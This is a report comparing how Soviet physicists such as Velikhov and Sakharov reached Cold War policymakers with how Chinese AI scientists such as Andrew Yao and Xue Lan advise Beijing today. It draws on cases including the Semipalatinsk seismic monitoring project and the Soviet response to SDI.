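# Chinese AI scientists' access to state policymaking compared with Soviet academicians

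## The scientists, their posts and the two systems they advised

During the Cold War, Soviet physicists met American and British colleagues to discuss nuclear weapons. Some of the Soviet physicists also advised their government, which was building these weapons. Since 2023, a group of Chinese computer scientists and policy scholars has signed statements with Western colleagues on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), and several of the signatories hold advisory posts in China. This report compares the two groups to examine how far scientists in a one-party state can carry a view they share with foreigners to policymakers, and whether it changes the policymakers' decisions.

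A Politburo, the small body at the top of the Communist Party, made the main decisions in the Soviet Union and still makes them in China, meeting in private. An American physicist who fails to persuade the White House can testify in Congress or write for a newspaper. Soviet scientists could do little of that before the late 1980s, and Chinese scientists can do little of it now on matters the Party regards as sensitive, so both groups have had to rely almost entirely on giving advice inside the system.

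Political scientists usually define an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain who share beliefs about cause and effect, standards for valid knowledge and a policy aim (Belfield 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*). A standard example is the nuclear weapons scientists and strategists behind the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which are meant to shoot down incoming missiles. When members of such a community in rival states jointly express a shared view, they have reached a transnational consensus.

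Agreement among experts is not enough to persuade a government. Drawing on earlier research, Belfield lists five conditions that help an epistemic community influence policy: the issue is uncertain and prominent; the community's members can reach decision-makers; the field has respected data and aims that fit existing institutions; the experts step in at an early or technical stage; and they look more credible and united than their rivals. Belfield applied the list to AI researchers in American and European laboratories, whose employers compete for them and who can threaten to leave. In a closed state, the leadership largely decides which experts have access and when.

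Soviet and Western physicists did much of their talking at Pugwash, a series of conferences on science and world affairs named after the Nova Scotia village where the first was held in 1957. Spencer's *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* records the recollections of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of the founders. The chemist Alexander Topchiev, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the first Soviet delegation, which was accompanied by officers of the KGB, the security police. Rotblat remembered an interpreter whose translations strayed so far from the speeches that a Russian-born American objected. At a meeting in 1973, a man whom Rotblat took for another KGB officer rebuked the head of the Soviet atomic energy commission in front of the foreigners, and he could not answer back. A few of the most eminent physicists ignored the KGB officers and said what they thought. Rotblat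 knew of no direct punishment, though some people stopped coming and the others drew their own conclusions. A smaller offshoot, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study (SADS) group, continued the discussions with only Soviet and American scientists. The nearest present equivalent is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists meet and issue joint statements.

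### Four degrees of access and influence

The word "access" can mean a seat on a committee that never meets, or a conversation with the general secretary on the eve of a decision. Four degrees keep such cases apart:

1. The scientist holds an advisory post.
2. Leaders hear the scientist in person.
3. Leaders hear the scientist on the decision at issue, before they take it.
4. The advice changes the decision: the leaders follow it, and would probably have decided otherwise without it.

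The first three steps are forms of access, and only the fourth is influence. A scientist can skip a step. For example, a memorandum may reach the Politburo in time even if its author never attends a meeting.

Each degree is harder to prove than the one before. Governments announce appointments, and state media report some meetings. To prove the third degree, a historian needs minutes, a dated document or the memoirs of someone who was present. Proving the fourth also requires some reason to think that the leaders had been leaning the other way. Even close colleagues can misjudge a scientist's position. Von Hippel (2013), one of Evgeny Velikhov's American partners, admitted in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that they dealt with Velikhov in 1983 and 1984 without knowing he was one of the advisers around Mikhail Gorbachev, the future Soviet leader. If outsiders today can find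 no route from a Chinese scientist to the top leadership, that is weak evidence that none exists.

### The Soviet system

The Academy of Sciences of the Soviet Union was both an honorary society and the country's leading organisation for basic research. Alexander (1982), in *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition*, a study for the American research institute RAND, counted 200 institutes attached to it. By early 1985 it had 260 full members, called academicians, and 520 lower-ranking corresponding members. The Academy formally answered to the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, which fixed the number of places. A department of the Party's Central Committee also supervised it.

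Members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences elected new members, and the Party did not always get its way. *Elections to the Soviet Academy of Sciences* (1985), a confidential cable from U.S. Embassy Moscow that has since been declassified, describes the case of Sergei Trapeznikov, a crony of the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. Members kept Trapeznikov out for a decade and then gave him only the lower rank, although he ran the department that supervised the Academy and could help or harm any member's career. In the December 1984 elections, about ten candidates stood for each place, and a Politburo member's son lost for the second time.

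The diplomats were commenting on work by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a US government monitoring office. Its analysts had found political overtones in the same elections and pointed to new members in economics with close ties to the Politburo. The two readings are compatible, because the embassy expected political pressure to vary across the Academy's divisions and to be strongest in the social sciences. For a physicist, the rank was worth having partly because the Party could not simply hand it out. The Party could not easily take it back either, and the Academy never expelled Andrei Sakharov, even during his years of exile.

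The Central Committee was nominally the Party's governing body between congresses. In practice, its permanent departments prepared papers and supervised the ministries, and the Politburo stood above it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Politburo*, an American account from Gorbachev's time, Party discipline allowed no dissent once the leadership had reached a decision. The third degree matters so much here because a scientist who wanted to change a decision had to intervene before it was made.

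The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, one of nine ministries that produced arms, was responsible for nuclear weapons. A Military-Industrial Commission coordinated the nine and drew its members from them, the Defence Ministry and the state planning agency. It checked whether proposed weapons were technically feasible and turned approved drafts into binding orders. Alexander regarded the commission as mainly a body for carrying out policy, although its control of technical analysis gave it some influence of its own. The Defence Ministry and the General Staff had sole control over military doctrine, force requirements and much of the Soviet position in arms talks until civilians began to challenge this under Gorbachev.

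Soviet civilian scientists took part in military work in several ways. Their institutes took military contracts, and individual scientists served as consultants or sat on panels and commissions. Some institute directors acted as what Alexander called "science entrepreneurs", taking their scientists' ideas to decision-makers and arguing for them. Civilian scientists did most of their military work before a weapon's formal design began, when a sceptic still had some chance of stopping it. Alexander, writing in 1982 from outside the Soviet Union, warned that information on Soviet military affairs was very incomplete.

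A senior Soviet scientist could also write to the leaders directly. *Academic science and secrecy in the late Stalin period* reproduces letters from Sergei Vavilov, then president of the Academy, to Joseph Stalin and to Lavrenty Beria, the security chief who oversaw the bomb project. Pyotr Kapitsa was the most persistent letter-writer. A telephone call could serve the same purpose but left less of a record for historians. Friendship with a leader was another route, though its value depended on who was in power. Velikhov's friendship with Gorbachev is the best-known example.

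Historians now credit Soviet scientists with more influence than in older accounts, where the Party commanded and the scientists obeyed. Kojevnikov (1999), in *Dialogues about knowledge and power in totalitarian political culture*, describes two privileged groups that needed each other and bargained, though never as equals. In the 1920s the Bolsheviks staffed their ministries with experts who were not communists and often disliked communism. A radical campaign in 1928 ended that arrangement, and a new one took shape from 1932. By about 1960, after the Soviet Union had built the bomb and Stalin had died, scientists had secured better terms. *Soviet science under control*, a doctoral dissertation, accepts that the Party controlled careers and foreign travel but also argues that influence ran in both directions.

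On Kojevnikov's account, much of the bargaining was about which questions counted as scientific and which as political. Physicists were clearly the people to ask whether a missile interceptor could tell a warhead from a decoy, but a Soviet leader could declare that whether to sign a treaty limiting interceptors was a political question and none of their business. A physicist with views on the treaty therefore had good reason to talk about the decoys. Chinese professors have the same incentive, because it is less risky for them to speak as experts on what an AI system might do than to say what the Party ought to do about it.

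### The Soviet physicists

Igor Kurchatov (1903–1960) was the scientific head of the Soviet atomic bomb project from 1943. He founded the Moscow laboratory that later became the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy and led it until his death.

Pyotr Kapitsa (1894–1984) worked in Cambridge for thirteen years, until 1934, when the Soviet government withdrew his permission to work abroad. According to *Science as Co-Producer of Soviet Polity* (2020), he lost a newly equipped laboratory in England, and the state built him an institute in Moscow. He resented the injustice but still recognized how generously the regime treated science. In 1945 he and Kurchatov were the two physicists on the Special Committee, headed by Beria, that ran the atomic bomb project. Kapitsa left the committee within months. He later won a Nobel Prize.

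He is easy to confuse with his son Sergei Kapitsa (1928–2012), who was also a physicist but, unlike his father, was not an academician. Sergei worked on particle accelerators, presented a weekly science programme on Soviet television and was a deputy chairman of the Committee of Soviet Scientists in the 1980s.

Lev Artsimovich (1909–1973) directed the work on electromagnetic isotope separation, which turned a laboratory instrument into an industrial process millions of times more productive. At the end of 1950 he took charge of research on controlled nuclear fusion. The Academy elected him a full member in 1953. Aleksandrov, Velikhov and colleagues (1973) record in his obituary, *Lev Andreevich Artsimovich*, that he headed the Academy's division of general physics and astronomy from 1957 until his death, sat on its governing Presidium and belonged to Pugwash's international committee. Both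 Kapitsas signed the obituary. Rotblat named him first among the Soviet Pugwash participants who did not care what the KGB men heard.

Mikhail Millionshchikov (1913–1973) had the most official career of the group. He started as an oilfield engineer and a student of turbulence, and became deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute in 1960 and a vice-president of the Academy. He led the Soviet group at Pugwash in the 1960s and, according to the biographical sketch *Mikhail Dmitrievich Millionshchikov*, chaired the Supreme Soviet of the Russian republic from 1967 until his death. Rotblat overstated this last office when he remembered Millionshchikov as the speaker of the Soviet parliament, a man "almost in the middle of government". The Russian republic was one of fifteen, the Union's leaders made the decisions that mattered, and a Supreme Soviet approved what the Party had already settled.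 Rotblat also put his death nine years too late. Millionshchikov's posts at the Academy and the institute are better evidence of his standing among the people who dealt with nuclear weapons.

Andrei Sakharov (1921–1989) was a junior researcher in June 1948 when he joined the physicist Igor Tamm's group to design a hydrogen bomb, as *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing* recounts. The Soviet Union first tested such a bomb in August 1953, and within months the Academy had made him a full member at 32. *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) attributes his freedom to campaign for human rights to his part in designing the bomb. That freedom ended when he denounced the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan of December 1979 and the Politburo banished him to Gorky, out of reach of foreign journalists.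 He returned to Moscow only in December 1986.

Evgeny Velikhov (1935–2024), of the next generation, wrote his student thesis in Artsimovich's department, developed experimental power generators with Millionshchikov's support, and took over the national fusion programme when Artsimovich died. The Academy elected him a full member in 1974 and made him a vice-president in 1978. He became a technical adviser to the Central Committee on advanced weapons, partly through his work on high-powered lasers. In the early 1980s he chaired the Academy's committee for arms control talks with the US National Academy of Sciences, and in 1983 he founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists to study arms control and approach Western scientists.

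Four of these six men, Kurchatov, Artsimovich, Millionshchikov and Velikhov, spent much of their careers at one institute that had grown out of the bomb project. Artsimovich and Velikhov also worked on fusion, a field in which Soviet laboratories exchanged results with foreign ones. They therefore had secret knowledge, official trust and a respectable reason to travel.

### The Chinese system

China's communists borrowed much of the Soviet structure, including a Politburo, a Central Committee and a national academy of sciences with elected academicians. Xi Jinping leads the Party as general secretary and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The commission is separate from the State Council, China's cabinet, which is led by Premier Li Qiang. An adviser to the State Council therefore does not automatically have access to decisions about weapons.

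Several government bodies with their own experts work on civilian AI policy, chiefly the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) surveys the state-linked institutions that work on AI safety. The industry ministry houses a think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which has run third-party tests of AI since 2018. TC260, a committee of the national standards body, writes technical standards for the safety of generative AI. Government-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai build and test models. A university professor who warns about AI competes for attention with the experts at all these institutions, many of whom help write the rules as part of their job.

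Outside scholars have several recognised channels into this system. A ministry can appoint them to an expert committee, which drafts principles or comments on proposed rules. The premier appoints some senior scholars and other public figures as State Council counsellors, who study problems and submit proposals through their own office. Universities, think tanks and the state news agency write internal reports that only officials may read. A leader who finds one useful can write an instruction on it, and the ministries then have to respond. At Politburo study sessions, an expert lectures on one subject and the general secretary then gives a speech on it.

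Outsiders can learn more about some of these channels than others. Committee membership is usually public. State media report study sessions, so the second degree of access is sometimes easy to establish. But the leadership chooses the subject and officials prepare the session in advance, so a lecture may as easily follow a decision as precede it. Internal reports can address a question while it is still open, so the third degree of access in China is most likely to occur through them, but they are closed to researchers and outsiders cannot check it.

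*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as frequent carriers of policy ideas in China, valued for their technical knowledge and their knowledge of other countries. The study, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and based on dozens of interviews, adds that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research in line with national aims.

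Businesspeople can also reach China's leaders, sometimes more quickly than scientists. In the weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met both Li and Xi. The Soviet Union had powerful weapons designers and factory directors, but it had no private owners of strategic technology to compete with its physicists for the leaders' attention.

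### The Chinese scientists and their colleagues

Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) is a theoretical computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in his field. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, he heads the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the newer College of AI. The institute's undergraduate class named after him has supplied founders and researchers to much of the country's AI industry. He is the only Chinese scientist here whose rank matches that of the Soviet academicians. The Chinese Academy of Sciences first elected him as a foreign member, then made him a full academician in 2017, after he gave up his United States citizenship. Yao is one of the main conveners of IDAIS.

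In June 2024 the state news agency Xinhua published Xi's reply to a letter from Yao, whom the headline called an academician and Tsinghua professor. Singer and colleagues describe the reply as praise for his scientific work. It is good evidence that the leadership honours Yao, but it doesn't indicate whether the leadership has asked for his opinion on the risks of AI.

Xue Lan is a scholar of public policy who does no technical work on AI and is not an academician, but on paper he has the strongest advisory record of the group. He chaired the Ministry of Science and Technology expert committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control. He leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and is dean of its Schwarzman Scholars programme, a master's course in which about four students in five come from abroad. Singer and colleagues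 call him "an important external adviser" to the State Council, a description that doesn't specify how often the council consults him or on what subjects.

Zhang Ya-Qin is an engineer who was president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, before he moved to Tsinghua to run an institute for AI research with industry. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Engineering elected him a foreign member, a grade reserved for people who are not Chinese citizens. He was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report of 2025, a survey of the evidence on risks from advanced AI that the British government commissioned from the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio. That international appointment carries no right to advise Beijing. His years at Baidu may have helped him get to know officials better than any committee would, but there is no public account of advice he gave them.

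Fu Ying is a diplomat and former vice minister of foreign affairs, one of the highest-ranking women in that ministry's history. She leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which runs a track II dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution, in which non-officials from China and the United States discuss policy. Elmgren and Guest list her as honorary chair of Xue's institute and describe both of them as well connected to policymakers. Her nearest Soviet counterpart is Georgy Arbatov, the Moscow specialist on the United States who also came to Pugwash. Rotblat distinguished him sharply from the physicists as "a politician", with whom it was harder to be open. A scientific consensus may reach the leadership more easily through someone like Fu, but listeners abroad then have to wonder how much of what she says is her own view and how much is the ministry's.

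Zeng Yi works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he is a professor but not an elected academician. He sits on the national committee for AI governance that Xue chaired, and directs an institute for AI safety in Beijing. He has spoken to the United Nations Security Council about the possibility that AI could cause human extinction, but there is no record of him addressing the Chinese Politburo.

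Xue, Yao, Fu and Zeng helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 to represent China abroad and advise its government.

### A provisional placing

For each person, the table gives the highest degree that the record supports and the most important gap. A higher degree on one decision implies nothing about the next. Kurchatov's authority over building the bomb, for example, did not automatically extend to its use or limitation.

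| Person | Highest degree on record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Kurchatov | Third, on how to build the bomb | How far leaders heeded him on nuclear policy |
| Pyotr Kapitsa | Third, for a few months in 1945; letters before and after | How much his letters weighed beside other advice |
| Artsimovich | First | Whether leaders heard him before they decided on missile defence |
| Millionshchikov | First; third if Rotblat judged rightly | What he told the government after Pugwash meetings |
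| Sakharov | Second | Whether his appeals moved any decision |
| Velikhov | Third, with a case for the fourth | What Gorbachev would have done without him |
| Yao | First, through CnAISDA, and an exchange of letters with Xi | Whether anyone in the leadership has sought his view on AI risk |
| Xue | First | Whether the State Council consulted him before particular decisions |
| Zhang | None in China | Any private advice to officials |
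| Fu Ying | First, after a career inside the government | Whether she still reports to serving leaders, and on what |
| Zeng | First | Whether his committee's advice travels above the ministry |

The evidence for Velikhov's place is stronger than the evidence for Millionshchikov's. Millionshchikov came back to the next meeting with questions from the generals in Moscow, and Rotblat inferred that he had argued the Western case to them. Nobody at Pugwash had heard him do it. Velikhov is on record as having taken part in a Central Committee review, around 1980, that ended in the rejection of a plan to put missile interceptors into orbit. That is the third degree, although he did not necessarily decide the outcome. The case for the fourth comes largely from people who worked beside him. Von Hippel and colleagues' appreciation of Velikhov was written by his lifelong friend Roald Sagdeev and three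 Americans who were his partners in arms control. They had seen more of his work than almost anyone, but they were also writing in his memory.

The Chinese entries are minimum estimates. Some Soviet archives opened after 1991 and many participants wrote memoirs, but the Chinese files are closed and the people involved are still working and have good reason to be discreet. One difference between the two lists may remain even with better records. Kurchatov, Sakharov and Artsimovich had worked on the bomb programme itself, and Velikhov advised on weapons before he argued for limiting them. The published careers of Yao, Xue and Zeng show no comparable role in a Chinese military programme, and Zhang worked in private companies before Tsinghua.

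## The view that a trusted scientist can move a closed leadership

Matthew Evangelista, an American political scientist, wrote *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995) to explain why Soviet and American scientists had affected Soviet arms policy. Political scientists who began studying private contacts across borders in the 1970s had expected those contacts to matter least in a country like the Soviet Union. They thought private groups might influence a democracy on subjects other than national security, but a secretive one-party state seemed closed to them.

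### Why a centralised state might be easier to move

Evangelista bases his explanation on what he calls domestic structure, above all how far a country centralises power. In the United States, a scientist's opponents can use the same routes to policymakers as the scientist, so a proposal that one office accepts may fail in the next. The Soviet Union had far fewer such routes, and the Party watched them. In January 1960, for example, when the president of the Academy wrote to the Central Committee to propose sending a delegation to a Pugwash meeting in Geneva, the question went up to the committee's Secretariat. But if an idea reached the top leader and he liked it, few bodies could block it.

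Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) takes its title from what happened when central control loosened. After 1989, Soviet scientists who favoured disarmament were freer to campaign for it but less able to get it carried out. Their opponents had gained the same freedom. Military officers in the new legislature argued publicly for more nuclear tests, and Soviet supporters of missile defence could look for allies in Washington. Evangelista added that increasing central control should have the opposite effect if other conditions stayed the same, including a "policy window", a moment when leaders are looking for new ideas.

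Velikhov's later career only partly fits this. He entered the Supreme Soviet hoping to reform the army but got little done there, as he told Spencer in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute* (1997). He blamed Gorbachev, who had put Party officials in charge of the committee on the armed forces, so he may have failed as much because he had lost his patron's support as because the state had become more open. He also denied that his influence had ended with the Soviet Union. In November 1991 he caught Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, at an airport and got him to sign decrees that protected the Kurchatov Institute.

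Risse-Kappen (1994), in *Ideas do not float freely*, used domestic structure to explain why similar ideas about security had different effects in the Soviet Union, the United States and Germany. A network of experts needs access to the political system and then a "winning coalition" to turn its ideas into policy. Evangelista argued that in the Soviet Union access was hard to gain but a coalition was comparatively easy to build, because one that included the general secretary needed few other members.

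Risse-Kappen hesitated to call the Soviet reformers an epistemic community. He thought they agreed mainly because they shared values, and that their expertise won recognition only when Gorbachev came to power and began to rely on it. Even then, others in Moscow disputed their expertise. This complicates the case for the scientists' influence, since it means Gorbachev had a large part in deciding who counted as an expert.

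### Seismometers at Semipalatinsk

The best evidence for Evangelista's view comes from a dispute over nuclear testing, which began with missile defence. On 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Velikhov formed the Committee of Soviet Scientists that spring. According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989), Velikhov wanted to teach a new generation, himself included, about arms control, and to reopen the earlier discussion of missile defence, this time with the Soviet side arguing against it.

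The committee wrote an open letter to American scientists. Only the Federation of American Scientists, a small arms-control group that von Hippel chaired, replied directly. It had joined a partial boycott of Soviet science over the treatment of Sakharov, but its leaders went to Moscow in November. Velikhov told Spencer that he had created a separate committee because groups like the federation did not want to deal with the official Academy.

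Velikhov already had some access by then. In August 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov announced a halt to tests of anti-satellite weapons. Velikhov said he got the idea at a meeting with American academicians and took it to Sergei Akhromeev, a senior general who later headed the General Staff. Von Hippel also thinks the meetings helped persuade the government. If so, Velikhov was influencing Soviet policy before Gorbachev came to power.

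In December 1984 the Central Committee invited Velikhov to accompany Gorbachev to Britain. Gorbachev became general secretary the following March, and at the end of July 1985 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined the moratorium. The United States refused, and its officials replied that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and might cheat by conducting small ones. Velikhov contributed a way to prove that the Soviet Union was keeping the moratorium, though neither he nor von Hippel claims that the committee thought of the moratorium itself.

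At a conference in Copenhagen that autumn, he suggested to von Hippel that a private foreign group might set up seismometers inside the Soviet Union. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, had been working on a similar plan. Early in 1986 Cochran wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev asking for permission. The Soviet Foreign Ministry found the plan unacceptable, and Cochran was ready to give up.

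Jeremy Stone, who ran the Federation of American Scientists, suggested trying the Academy instead. In March 1986, at Airlie House in Virginia, Cochran put his idea to a Soviet delegation led by Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Academy's Space Research Institute and Velikhov's deputy on the committee. The delegation liked the plan. The next month von Hippel went to Moscow with a group of parliamentarians to see the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and they exchanged polite statements over tea and cookies. Von Hippel then took the group to Velikhov, who asked at once whether they had any good ideas, and the two physicists agreed to hold a workshop in May.

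Participants at the workshop considered three plans. The parliamentarians could monitor a moratorium only if the United States joined it, and a seismologist from the US Geological Survey needed his government's consent, but the NRDC could proceed without either. According to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), Velikhov spent the weekend consulting colleagues and seeking government approval, then signed an agreement for stations around the main test sites of both countries. The NRDC raised a million dollars from American foundations. Its seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July and set up within about 200 kilometres of the Semipalatinsk test site.

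Velikhov also brought foreign scientists to meet Gorbachev that month. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev a recording made in Norway of an earthquake off Alaska and, at almost the same time, a half-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan. The earthquake drowned out the explosion at low frequencies, but the explosion was clear once seismologists filtered those frequencies out, so a government could not count on hiding a small test behind an earthquake. *Pravda*, the Party newspaper, reported the meeting on its front page.

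The Politburo discussed the monitoring project only when it was already under way, and accounts of what followed differ. In von Hippel and Kurokawa's *Citizen Scientist* (2019), hardliners strongly oppose the project, Gorbachev afterwards suggests that Velikhov drop it, and Velikhov answers, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." In an earlier telling by von Hippel, Gorbachev only wonders whether to let it go ahead. Velikhov's own 1997 account omits this reply. He said he had discussed the idea with Gorbachev and Akhromeev before going to Copenhagen, and that a Central Committee secretary had promised to support it. By his account, members at the meeting complained that the Americans were offering nothing in return and asked for more study, while the Defence Ministry thought the stations too close to the test site and spoke of treason. After the others left, Velikhov asked Gorbachev what to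 do and got a vague answer that left him "more or less" free.

So Gorbachev was either presented with a fait accompli or chose to ignore the project. In both cases it went ahead against the wishes of the Foreign Ministry, the military and much of the Politburo, and it is hard to see how it could have done so without Velikhov. This is the clearest case of a scientist's influence in the Soviet record of the 1980s. It departs a little from Evangelista's model because many powerful people objected, though they could not stop Velikhov unless Gorbachev joined them. Gorbachev also had a moratorium to defend, and he might have given Velikhov much less freedom on a proposal that conflicted with one of his own policies.

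Most senior officials in Washington disliked the project, but junior officials handled much of it as routine business. Evangelista notes that export licences for sensitive equipment were approved fairly smoothly, while Soviet scientists had trouble getting visas. Soviet seismologists did not reach Nevada until 1988. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt larger American tests if the Soviet Union kept to its moratorium, but an American moratorium did not become law for another six years. By then Gorbachev had resumed testing, in February 1987, and stopped again.

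### The cheap answer to Star Wars

The Soviet leaders also had to decide whether to match SDI. Velikhov had already helped to reject a plan to orbit interceptors, proposed by Vladimir Chelomey, one of the country's leading missile designers. Late in 1983 the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, asked Velikhov to chair a group on the American programme. Its report, still classified when Velikhov spoke to Spencer, described the weaknesses of lasers and other beam weapons.

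In 1984 Sagdeev and Andrei Kokoshin, a military historian on the committee, led an unclassified study. They took descriptions of the proposed weapons from American magazines and did rough calculations like those the American physicist Richard Garwin had long used against missile defence. They concluded that the laser stations would be huge and easy to attack, and that a defender would struggle to tell real warheads from light decoys in space. The Soviet Union could therefore defeat the system for much less than the system would cost to build. They called this an "asymmetric response". When they published a version as a book in 1986, angry citizens wrote to demand their prosecution for giving away Soviet plans.

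After advice from Velikhov and Sagdeev, Gorbachev told *Time* magazine in September 1985 that missile defence was "sheer fantasy", and he later said an effective answer would cost a tenth of what the Americans were spending. Von Hippel reports that over the next two years the Soviet government phased out most of the similar programmes Gorbachev had inherited. In 1989 von Hippel claimed only that the committee had "helped persuade" Gorbachev, and he described its direct effect on the American debate as negligible.

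Velikhov was also modest, at least about his political influence. The Central Committee and the ministries believed the Americans were so far ahead that they would build SDI in any case. They pressed this view on Gorbachev, and Velikhov said he was "not strong enough to counteract it". His advice seems to have settled what the Soviet Union would build before it resolved how much the leaders should worry about SDI. That would explain why Gorbachev could dismiss SDI as a fantasy in 1985 and still let a summit collapse over it a year later.

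Velikhov's claim that the Soviet Union spent nothing on Star Wars is harder to accept, because Georgy Arbatov later complained that Moscow's own propaganda against the program had encouraged costly and unnecessary Soviet responses.

*Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, draws mainly on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Central Committee's secretary for the defence industry. These documents do not depend on the physicists' memories, and they contain no uniform Soviet view of SDI. The military, the defence industry and the political leaders worked out positions among themselves, and Podvig concluded that SDI made arms control harder instead of hastening the end of the Cold War. These findings help the scientists' case against those who give Reagan all the credit, but they also make it less likely that private advice to Gorbachev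 was enough to change policy.

### Sakharov, Yakovlev and the decision of February 1987

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the goal of nuclear disarmament, but Gorbachev would accept a first round of cuts only if Reagan kept SDI within the limits of the 1972 ABM Treaty for ten years. Reagan refused. Gorbachev had tied the issues into one package, so the refusal also delayed an agreement on medium-range missiles in Europe.

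American scientists had been arguing against such a link for some time. In April 1985 Stone told a Moscow audience that they had it backwards. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, reproduces his argument that Congress would pay for Star Wars if no cuts were in prospect, but that political support for it would disappear once both sides were disarmed. Moscow needed cuts more than it needed legal assurances about the treaty. The Soviet leadership did not act on this argument for nearly two years.

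Sakharov returned from exile in December 1986, shortly before a scientists' forum on disarmament that Velikhov was organising in Moscow. In *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, von Hippel (2017) describes visiting Sakharov's apartment with Stone on 11 February. Stone urged Sakharov to tell Gorbachev to ignore SDI and accept nuclear cuts, and Sakharov said he had been thinking along the same lines. Three days later he argued this publicly at the forum, where some Soviet strategists attacked him. Von Hippel then repeated Sakharov's recommendation in front of Gorbachev at the Kremlin. The KGB had recorded the conversation in the apartment, and its head sent Gorbachev extracts. Someone, perhaps Gorbachev, had underlined passages, mostly facts about the two sides' warheads.

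On 25 February, Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest political advisers, sent him a memorandum in favour of breaking the link. His main argument was public opinion in Europe and the United States. The Politburo met the next day and agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately. In December, Gorbachev and Reagan signed the treaty that eliminated all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

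Sakharov's argument reached Gorbachev in time, which puts him at the third degree on this decision, one step above his provisional place. It is much less clear that he changed the decision. Gorbachev wrote in his book *Perestroika* that the forum had made a great impression on him, but he wrote the book partly for foreign readers, who would have welcomed that claim. Others had been giving him the same advice in private. Velikhov recalled that Gorbachev had at first been willing to settle the medium-range missiles separately, and that tying them to SDI had then wasted half a year. Yakovlev's memorandum is the more likely immediate cause, because Gorbachev trusted him and he wrote it on the eve of the meeting, addressing the political gain that the Politburo had to weigh. Sakharov's speech probably made the concession easier to defend, and the earlier work on countermeasures made it look safe.

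The Politburo also conceded less than Sakharov had asked for. He wanted Moscow to stop tying cuts in strategic (long-range) weapons to SDI. According to Akhromeev's memoirs, which Evangelista cites, Shevardnadze was ready to do that in December 1987, but Akhromeev and a senior diplomat still insisted that the Americans give up missile defences first. Von Hippel therefore exaggerates when he writes that the leadership endorsed Sakharov's view within two weeks.

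Velikhov's part in the decision is also uncertain. In their tribute, von Hippel and colleagues say that he and Sagdeev had been making the same arguments to Gorbachev as Sakharov. But when Spencer asked Velikhov whether he had urged Gorbachev simply to ignore SDI, he said no.

### The economic explanation

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) make the main case against giving so much credit to ideas and the people who carried them in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*. They accept that new ideas played some part in Soviet policy, but argue that these ideas were largely "endogenous" to economic decline, meaning the decline produced them or made leaders willing to listen. On this view, a country that can no longer afford a global rivalry will look for reasons to wind it down and will find someone to supply them.

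Soviet economic growth slowed from 1960, slowed more sharply in the mid-1970s and halved between 1975 and 1980. In the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one, according to Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimates that probably overstated Soviet performance. Britain's growth lagged Germany's by only 0.8 points a year between 1893 and 1913, and that was enough to alarm British politicians and change the country's foreign policy. The Soviet Union was also a challenger that had never come close to catching up. Even on the CIA's figures, its output peaked at 57 per cent of the American level, in 1970.

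Those who credit the scientists can reply that decline had been visible for a decade before Soviet policy changed. Brooks and Wohlforth answer that each further year of stagnation made it harder to mistake for a temporary slump. They also looked for evidence among Soviet hardliners, who felt the economic pressure but had little interest in new ideas from the West. Akhromeev could be an example. He did not follow the physicists, but von Hippel writes that by 1988 he too agreed that only bold steps would end the Cold War.

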